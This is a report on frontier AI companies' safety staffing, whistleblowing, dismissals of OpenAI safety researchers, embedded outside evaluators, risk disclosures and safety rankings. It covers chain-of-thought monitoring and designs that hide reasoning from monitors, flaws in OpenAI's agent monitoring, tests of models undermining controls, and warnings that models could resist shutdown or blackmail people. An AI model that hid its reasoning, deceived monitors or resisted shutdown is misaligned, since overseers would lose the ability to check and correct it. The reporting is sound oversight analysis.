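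xAI does have a published framework, and the August 2025 version contained something rare, a numerical limit related to loss of control. xAI would release a model only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts its own beliefs. A number is useful because outsiders can check it. This one was lenient, at least by later standards. In Meta's 2026 comparison, four of five models scored between 89 and 96 for honesty on MASK, though Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 40.5. An honest model could also still be dangerous in other ways.

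Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed questions. After the image scandal, xAI began recruiting more safety staff, but one advertised job involved detecting abuse, spam and threats to children, so the new staff may not work on catastrophic risk.

Musk's theory of safety may partly explain why xAI's safety team is small. When he launched xAI, he argued that an AI built to seek the truth would want to preserve humanity because it would find people interesting. If a model's curiosity makes it safe, a company needs fewer people working on safety. But nobody has shown that curiosity has this effect, and xAI would need safety researchers to test whether it does.

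### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. On its website, the company says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" (quoted in Singh, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). SSI has no separate safety unit because it treats safety and capability as a single problem. It plans to improve its systems' capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them.

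SSI raised $1 billion from investors on the strength of that plan in its first few months, and about $2 billion more in 2025 at a valuation of at least $30 billion. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, invested in July 2026 without disclosing the amount. Singh cites The Economist's figures of $5 billion for Nvidia's investment and $8 billion in total, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion. According to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026), SSI expects the deal to increase its compute tenfold within a year.

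SSI had about 20 employees at the time of the 2025 funding round, which valued it at roughly $1.5 billion per employee. By August 2026 it had more than 50. It has said very little publicly about their work. According to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, SSI's website has little more than a 223-word mission statement, the company discourages staff from naming it on LinkedIn, and job candidates must leave their phones in a signal-blocking cage. Sutskever has said that the research concerns "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", as The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* reports.

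Outsiders can't use this information to test SSI's main claim, that safety is ahead of capability. They would need to know what SSI's systems can do and how reliably SSI can control them. Counting safety staff doesn't help either, because if safety is part of everyone's job, SSI could count all its employees and a critic could count none.

SSI also says that having no products to sell protects its work from short-term commercial pressure. This would solve the problem Sutskever's team had at OpenAI, where it competed for compute with people building products. The protection is easy to maintain while investors are eager to put in more money, but they will eventually want a return, and SSI's staff may feel pressure to hurry if a rival seems close to superintelligence.

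As chief executive, Sutskever can hold back a system without having to persuade a manager who has a launch date to meet. No head of safety at the larger companies is known to have this much authority. But SSI has not publicly described anyone who could stop him if he were wrong, so much depends on his judgment.

SSI originally planned to release nothing before superintelligence, which would have left outsiders with no weaker system to examine first. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually. In August 2026 Globes reported that SSI might soon present its first language model. If SSI published its safety tests with that model and let outsiders repeat them, outsiders could begin to check whether SSI's control over its systems was keeping up with the systems' abilities.

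## Employee protest, dismissals and outside evaluators

Employees who think their company is neglecting a catastrophic risk can argue with managers, complain to the board or a regulator, speak publicly, or resign. Few safety researchers can block a launch, so most have to press the executives who can. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also let outside evaluators work on their premises, and worried staff can talk to them, within limits.

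### What protest costs

Employees give up the least by arguing internally, because they keep their salary, shares and access to models. But managers can let the matter drop, as Google did with Turner's proposal on military contracts. Employees can also complain to the board, which can overrule management, but directors depend on executives for most of what they know. A regulator can demand documents, but much of what worries safety researchers is legal.

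AI companies pay staff partly in equity that vests, which means employees earn it gradually. An employee who resigns, or who is fired for speaking publicly, gives up whatever has not yet vested. For example, a researcher whose $4 million in shares vests evenly over four years would keep $1 million and give up $3 million if she quit after one year. Coxon left Anthropic before any of his shares there had vested.

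People who leave also lose access to unreleased models, so what they know soon goes out of date. Leike kept that kind of access by moving to Anthropic, but a critic who does this then works for a competitor.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI also threatened departing staff with the loss of equity they had already earned. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that the company asked them to sign an agreement never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was often worth millions of dollars.

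Company documents also let OpenAI exclude former employees from the occasional events where they could sell their equity. Because OpenAI was private, they had few other ways to sell. Some had only seven days to decide whether to sign.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused. He said he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power and carried his signature. He may not have read them closely, but he was responsible for them either way. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual.

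OpenAI never carried out the threat, but that is a weak defence because the threat could keep people quiet anyway. The threat also makes the earlier public record harder to interpret, since people who left before May 2024 without complaining may have had nothing to complain about or may have been protecting their savings.

Anthropic had put similar terms in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote in July 2024 that routine use of these terms conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic was removing them.

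### The "Right to Warn" letter and California's law

On June 4, 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

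The next month, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that staff had needed the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

The signatories of the open letter made four demands. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, has since met parts of two of them.

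| Demand | What companies have done | What California requires |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no use of equity to punish it | OpenAI withdrew its terms; Anthropic's policy rules out agreements that discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly | Developers cannot use contracts to stop safety staff reporting catastrophic dangers to certain officials and managers |
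| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI set up a hotline and published its policy on raising concerns | Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and pass reports to directors every quarter; no independent body |
| A culture that lets staff criticise the company openly while protecting trade secrets | Varies; Anthropic's staff have publicly contradicted their employer | Nothing |
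| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels fail | No known promise from a leading company | Nothing |

Companies have good reason to resist the last demand. An employee who decides that other channels have failed could publish details that help a rival or a criminal, and nobody could undo the disclosure. Without protection for such disclosures, however, a company that ignores a warning can still punish the person who makes it public.

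California's law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

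If a dismissed employee sues, they must first show that a protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Placing this burden of proof on the company helps employees a great deal, because companies usually hold most of the records.

The act still doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator. It is also poorly suited to early warnings, because a researcher who fears that a planned model design will be impossible to monitor in two years may struggle to show a specific danger now.

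In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over what he called a "loss of control". He counted the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, staff at several AI companies tried a less risky form of public protest by signing a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who signed the letter, described it as a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. The two descriptions are compatible if the signatories wanted the US government to lead the international effort.

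In a post quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang counted 1,385 other signatories and guessed that they made up about 8–10% of all employees at the leading companies. Her guess implies roughly 14,000 to 17,000 employees in total, and it depends heavily on which companies and jobs she included. Large numbers still offer signatories some protection, because a company that can quietly dismiss one critic could hardly dismiss a tenth of its staff.

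Amodei and Altman endorsed the idea of pacing in September, after Coxon's resignation. They could do so without committing their companies to slow down, because the letter had asked for government action. The first step in Amodei's plan, bringing in outside evaluators, was one that a company could take alone, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Within about three weeks, OpenAI dismissed the researcher who had been its main technical contact with one of those evaluators.

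### Korbak, Balesni and Wang

OpenAI dismissed that researcher, Tomek Korbak, at the same time as Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought. Its co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

By summer 2026, AI company staff were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. These designs could make models more capable, but would leave less written reasoning for monitors to check. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel that included chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and by August had written a similar proposal with some colleagues. Balesni says he discussed it with a board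 member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused" but shared the worry about a race towards models nobody could monitor. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see messages exchanged with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Security staff asked all three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

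In the statement carried by Financial Express, OpenAI's research leaders accused the three of mishandling sensitive information and said the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". They added that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved Signal for this use, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

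The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. They also say OpenAI gave them different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and Balesni says he was told he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, The Indian Express reported. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the access itself was not a problem, so the public still has no clear reason for Wang's dismissal.

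According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above its near-term interests. One fact against this is that all three had publicly criticised OpenAI or the pace of AI development without losing their jobs, and Korbak had written that he was "very happy" to be allowed to. But OpenAI has not identified the information it says they mishandled, and the disappearing messages may have destroyed evidence that could have supported either side.

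OpenAI may have been conducting a genuine leak investigation, which may have led to these three because they talked to outsiders more than most colleagues did. But talking to outsiders was part of Korbak's job. He has called for clear rules for those conversations, which suggests the company lacked them. If so, staff working with evaluators could not easily know what would get them dismissed. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns.

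In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on the team, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He also said he had earlier annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said his warnings had not led to his dismissal.

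In October 2026 the three researchers wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees, urging the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors. OpenAI replied that it was finalising the contracts.

### METR at Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor who has nearly the same access to a company's systems and staff as an employee. Anthropic has come closest to this arrangement so far. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that METR staff had started work on these terms. Six of them have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

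Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted text, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, so Anthropic seems to have made concessions. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

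Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, by default, model architecture, the internal design of its models. It fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after an internal review. The fear of leaks is reasonable, since METR's *Updates* disclosed two security incidents at METR in 2026, though METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. But Korbak and Balesni thought outsiders would increasingly need this kind of architectural information. An evaluator who doesn't know how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down will find it harder to judge whether reading the written reasoning is enough.

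METR's earlier work is some evidence of its independence. In a 2025 pilot, it judged that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models automating research was very low, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this (METR, 2026). According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for such work, though companies give it free access to their models. It therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic for income, but it needs Anthropic's cooperation to do the work.

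### OpenAI's pilot and its later programme

In an OpenAI pilot from July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. The pilot was separate from METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI received a 61-page report and had the right to redact the broad summary released to the public. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The pilot found weaknesses in the system, so evaluators can be useful to a company even when they have little freedom to publish.

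On November 16 OpenAI announced a larger programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR is one of the four evaluators, although Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from it. The terms differ a good deal between evaluators.

| Evaluator | Team and length | Subject | Limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; began October 2026 | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or, by default, model architecture | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
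| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (pilot) | One person each; three weeks | Monitoring of internal agents | Accompanied on site; only some technical staff | Summary only; OpenAI could redact it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people; four months | Whether models try to undermine controls, and whether anyone would notice | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI can withhold material on security, technical or intellectual-property grounds | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
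| METR at OpenAI (November programme) | Not public | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Pre-approved models, documents and researchers | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not public | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", undefined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

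Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees talk to one another. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so a worried employee can't use this channel without the company finding out.

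Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This stops evaluators from publishing rumours, but it also lets the company refuse to confirm something true. Apollo won the right to disclose such a refusal, so readers can learn that something is missing even if they don't learn what it is. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

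OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Korbak called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" from which the company was quietly retreating. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes a similar case, though the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the four projects but considers the access nothing like an employee's. He is right, judging by the published terms, and Anthropic has kept its version of the promise much more fully.

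### Could evaluators replace an internal unit?

None of these evaluators can delay a launch. They can only publish criticism or give it to the company, whose executives decide how to respond. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but those examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its conduct. METR, which Anthropic invited in, has no such authority behind it.

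Outside reviews have also tended to come late. METR published its criticism of the argument about Opus 4.6 about three months after Anthropic released the model, and its reviews of two sections of the August 2026 Risk Report came out in October and November. Six people working full time inside the company may be quicker, but they cannot read everything a company of Anthropic's size produces. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, makes this objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* and argues that the team should grow as models become more capable.

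Using AI to read more of the records doesn't yet solve the problem. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, but Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation, said the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Evaluators can tell the public when they think the company is wrong, which is an advantage over internal safety staff. An internal unit with authority over launches might approve a dangerous model under pressure, and outsiders might never hear about the argument. An evaluator with the right to publish makes this harder to hide, but it is a poor substitute for an internal unit that can stop the launch.

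A company could give evaluators more power by agreeing not to release a model until they had published their findings. It could even require their approval, though evaluators who had approved a model might then be reluctant to admit they had missed something. Neither company has announced such a rule. Zvi notes that OpenAI's programme doesn't yet examine whether the company follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would see how test results inform release decisions.

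## What companies say about the risk and what they spend on it

The evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can compare a company's public statements with its records. Everyone else has to rely on what companies choose to tell tax officials, investors, customers and journalists, and a company may describe the same danger differently to each. Figures for spending on the danger are scarcer and rarely comparable.

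### OpenAI's charter and tax filings

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if another company came closer to building AGI safely, OpenAI would stop competing and put its resources at that company's disposal. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, had argued for this "merge and assist" clause, and protecting it was his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the investment deal closed, he found that the deal let Microsoft veto any such merger, according to Tech Brew's summary of the New Yorker investigation. This account comes from the notes of Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's main competitor, but insiders also told the magazine that the charter had stopped guiding the company's behaviour.

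OpenAI also described its mission every year in Form 990, the public tax return of US nonprofits. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reproduced the wording from each filing.

| Tax years | What OpenAI wrote about safety | What it wrote about money |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | It wants to help the world build "safe AI technology" | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
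| 2021 | It will develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology | The same |
| 2022–2023 | It will build AI that "safely benefits humanity" | The same |
| 2024 | Nothing | Nothing |

Gioino writes that "safely" appeared in every earlier filing, but in the texts she reproduces, the word first appears in the filing for 2022. Before that, OpenAI wrote of "safe" technology. The filing for 2024, released in November 2025, is the first that doesn't mention safety. It also drops the line about financial return. That omission got less attention but may be more informative about the company's situation, because in late 2024 OpenAI accepted $6.6 billion from investors on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it restructured as a more ordinary business.

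The new wording in OpenAI's tax return is weak evidence that its priorities changed in 2024. The new sentence, that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, is almost word for word how the 2018 charter stated the mission. OpenAI had used it in public for years, including years when it was setting up safety teams. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, thinks it shows OpenAI putting profits ahead of safety. OpenAI says that its words and approach changed to serve the same goal, and its website still describes safety as part of the mission.

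Ebrahim makes a narrower and stronger argument that it will be hard to hold the directors accountable for safety if neither the nonprofit's mission nor the company's mentions it. A charity regulator arguing that OpenAI's directors had neglected safety could once have quoted the organisation's tax return.

### Altman's explanation

While reporting the same investigation, the New Yorker's journalists asked to speak to OpenAI researchers who worked on existential safety. A company representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

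One representative's confusion doesn't prove what a company's researchers do. OpenAI employed alignment researchers at the time, and the nonprofit Future of Life Institute had been grading the company on "existential safety" since at least the previous summer. Still, companies usually prepare their press staff to talk about what they want to be known for, and in 2023 OpenAI had publicised its Superalignment team and the 20% pledge.

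Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". He also defended changing his mind, saying that some people want a leader who is absolutely sure of what he thinks and sticks to it, but AI changes extremely quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* gives an example of how his position changed. In 2019 Altman warned publicly that all of GPT-2, an early language model, might be too dangerous to release, but a few years later he gave the public far more capable models for free.

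He was right to change his mind about GPT-2, which turned out to be much less dangerous than OpenAI had feared. But this doesn't explain what he learned about the risk of extinction, which in 2023 he wanted governments to treat as a global priority. A fast-changing field is also a reason to make some promises in advance, before anyone can make money by breaking them.

Altman's position soon seemed to change again. Within about five months of the interview's publication, OpenAI had paused training twice and he had endorsed pacing frontier AI development. Anyone predicting OpenAI's behaviour from his April remarks would have missed this. The institute's reviewers similarly found that reassuring messages from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation.

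### Anthropic's prospectus

In September 2026, Anthropic circulated a draft of its prospectus, the document in which a company must describe itself to investors before selling shares to the public. Of its 261 pages, 80 covered risks and fewer than 50 covered business metrics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

The version that Anthropic filed publicly in late October had 335 pages. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* and an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, both give 93 pages of risks, while NDTV counted 94. Either count is about 28% of the document. SpaceX, a rival that now owns xAI, used 38 of more than 250 pages for its risks, or about 15%.

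The page count is more misleading about the content. Those 93 pages cover everything that might hurt an investor, including the loss of key staff, new regulation, copyright disputes and taxes on AI. Zvi read the filing closely for *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. A reader told of 94 pages of warnings "including" a threat to humanity could easily assume that most of them are about that threat.

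Though brief, the passages are highly unusual for a share offering. Anthropic states that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or give it a high degree of autonomy. The company warns that models might resist being shut down, or blackmail people to stay in operation. As AI does more of the work of building AI, it could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, and new models could arrive faster than Anthropic can evaluate them. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors to fund a race towards more autonomous systems even though it concedes that safety might not keep up.

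Anthropic employees had spoken more bluntly to other audiences. In September, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months an AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. That same month, Hubinger estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

### Why companies disclose risks they don't have to reduce

US securities law explains much of the length. A company selling shares to the public must describe the main risks, and buyers can sue if it leaves out something important. Suppose a company sells shares at $100 without mentioning that its models have attacked outsiders, and the price falls to $60 when the attacks become known. Buyers can sue for the $40 they lost on each share. If the company had described the attacks in its prospectus, they would have a much weaker case, even if it had done nothing to prevent further attacks.

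Lawyers add warnings freely because an extra one costs almost nothing and a missing one can cost billions. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common. The law leaves investors to decide whether a risk is worth taking. It doesn't require the company to reduce the risk, and people who never bought a share have no claim under it, although they would suffer most of the harm in a catastrophe.

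The threat of lawsuits makes companies more honest about what has already gone wrong. American courts have let investors sue companies for presenting a risk as hypothetical after it had happened. Anthropic cited the year's cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous AI can do, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

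A prospectus is therefore poor evidence of how worried a company is, and may also be poor evidence of what it will do. Zvi concluded from Anthropic's filing that the company would not slow down on its own and was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. About a month later, Anthropic paused general release of its new advanced models without waiting for anyone else.

Investors learned that Anthropic had operating expenses of $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for the computing power to train and run its models. That figure does not separate safety research from other work. Anthropic also committed $200 million to working with governments on AI's effects on the economy and society, which is a different subject from loss of control.

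### "Superintelligence" as a product

Companies have also started using the word "superintelligence" for products they hope to sell. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone, an assistant that would know its users well and help them reach their own goals. He contrasted this with other companies' plans to automate all valuable work centrally. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, but most of the letter was about what people could do with it.

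Microsoft calls its version "humanist superintelligence", which Mustafa Suleyman presents as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. Alignment researchers are still trying to find out how to make AI do that, and the name doesn't bring them any closer. Suleyman is more candid about this problem in his essay than the name suggests.

These names describe who the AI is for, but not how capable it will be or who could switch it off. A personal assistant that books travel might be a very good product without being close to superintelligence in the older sense. If both are called superintelligence, a warning about superintelligence starts to sound like a complaint about an assistant. A company can also more easily count people who test that assistant for privacy leaks as working on "superintelligence safety".

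### Staff and papers

The public staff counts come from different years and very different sources. In August 2024, Google DeepMind's AGI safety team had 30 to 50 people, and OpenAI had about 16 safety staff by Kokotajlo's estimate. xAI had two or three safety staff in 2025, including people working on misuse. According to Zvi, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, but that total covers the whole company, not just safety staff.

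These numbers can't be used to rank the companies because their definitions differ, but the gap between xAI and the others is too large for those differences to explain. The institute's reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI as of June 2026.

Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, up to 2025. Finke used an AI model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, then fitted a trend for each company. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic, which surprised him.

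Readers found serious problems with Finke's count. It left out Anthropic's separate alignment site, where the company publishes much of its safety research. DeepMind also publishes much scientific work unrelated to its leading language models, which lowers its safety share. Finke accepted that the count needed a second version.

The worst problem with using paper counts to measure a company's safety effort is that companies keep most of their research on improving leading models secret, while safety research is often safe to publish. The counts therefore reflect publication policy at least as much as effort. For example, if a company has 100 safety projects and 400 capability projects, and publishes 40 of the first and 10 of the second, 80% of its papers are about safety but only 20% of its projects are.

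### Compute

Anthropic has released the most useful figure so far. In September 2026, it proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI developers report how they divide their compute, and it was the first to do so. Safety work took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July, and about 12% of the compute for research carried out by AI itself, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Since the 6% covers all research, safety must have taken less than 6% of the compute for research that AI did not carry out.

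Six percent sounds low for a company founded on this concern. Anthropic calls the figure conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports the company's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on processors. Both points are fair. Working out why a monitoring scheme might fail may take little compute, while training a large model takes tens of thousands of chips.

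Other features of the figure make Anthropic look better. It leaves out the compute used to serve customers. If, hypothetically, research used half of Anthropic's compute, safety would get 3% of the total. One week is also a small sample, and Anthropic chose the week.

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind has released an equivalent figure. The 1% to 2% that the New Yorker reported for OpenAI's Superalignment team covers only that team and may be a share of a different total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and serving users. Combining those estimates with a safety percentage from each company would show roughly how much compute each gave to safety, but only Anthropic has supplied a percentage.

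### The AI Safety Index

The best-known comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), relies on expert judgment rather than counts. Seven specialists in AI and its governance graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

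The table also includes scores from the previous summer's edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), where 4.0 is an A.

| Company | Score, 2025 | Score, 2026 | Overall grade, 2026 | Safety frameworks, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | C | D |
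| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Existential safety was the weakest area, with six of the nine companies failing. The reviewers called the companies' efforts there "entirely inadequate". They warned that "detection is not prevention" and doubted that reading a model's chain of thought or studying its internal workings would be enough, since a monitor may reveal scheming without giving anyone a way to stop it.

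Anthropic's overall score barely changed in the year it dropped its promise to pause, although the reviewers criticised that decision. Only four of the 37 indicators cover existential safety, and a company can make up for a poor result there with good ones elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, earned a B+ for information sharing. The last column, where Anthropic and OpenAI tie, is the most relevant for someone who cares mainly about superintelligence.

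Companies also score higher on the index when they document their practices. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, so the reviewers had less information about them, and all four finished in the bottom half. They may deserve those rankings, but a company with good practices that disclosed little would also score badly. Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

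The panel is expert but hardly neutral on the size of the danger. It includes Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who have warned about AI for years, and the institute campaigns to reduce extreme risks. Reviewers who thought extinction unlikely might have given higher grades for existential safety. They would probably still have ranked the companies in a similar order, because the top-ranked companies publish more evidence of actual work.

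The index's advice on who decides whether to release a model is perhaps its most useful part. The reviewers want OpenAI to stop its leadership from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of its executives. They found no procedure at xAI linking dangerous test results to release decisions.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so the grades don't reflect the Hugging Face attack, the pauses that followed it or the arrival of embedded evaluators. This was still the latest edition in early December.

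### How the definition changes the result

In an invented example, two companies each employ 1,000 researchers. At Company A, 30 people study loss of control, 90 build safeguards against misuse and 280 make products more reliable. Company B has 60, 40 and 100 people in the same jobs.

| Who counts as safety staff | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| People studying loss of control | 30 (3%) | 60 (6%) |
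| Those, plus people working on misuse | 120 (12%) | 100 (10%) |
| Those, plus people working on reliability | 400 (40%) | 200 (20%) |

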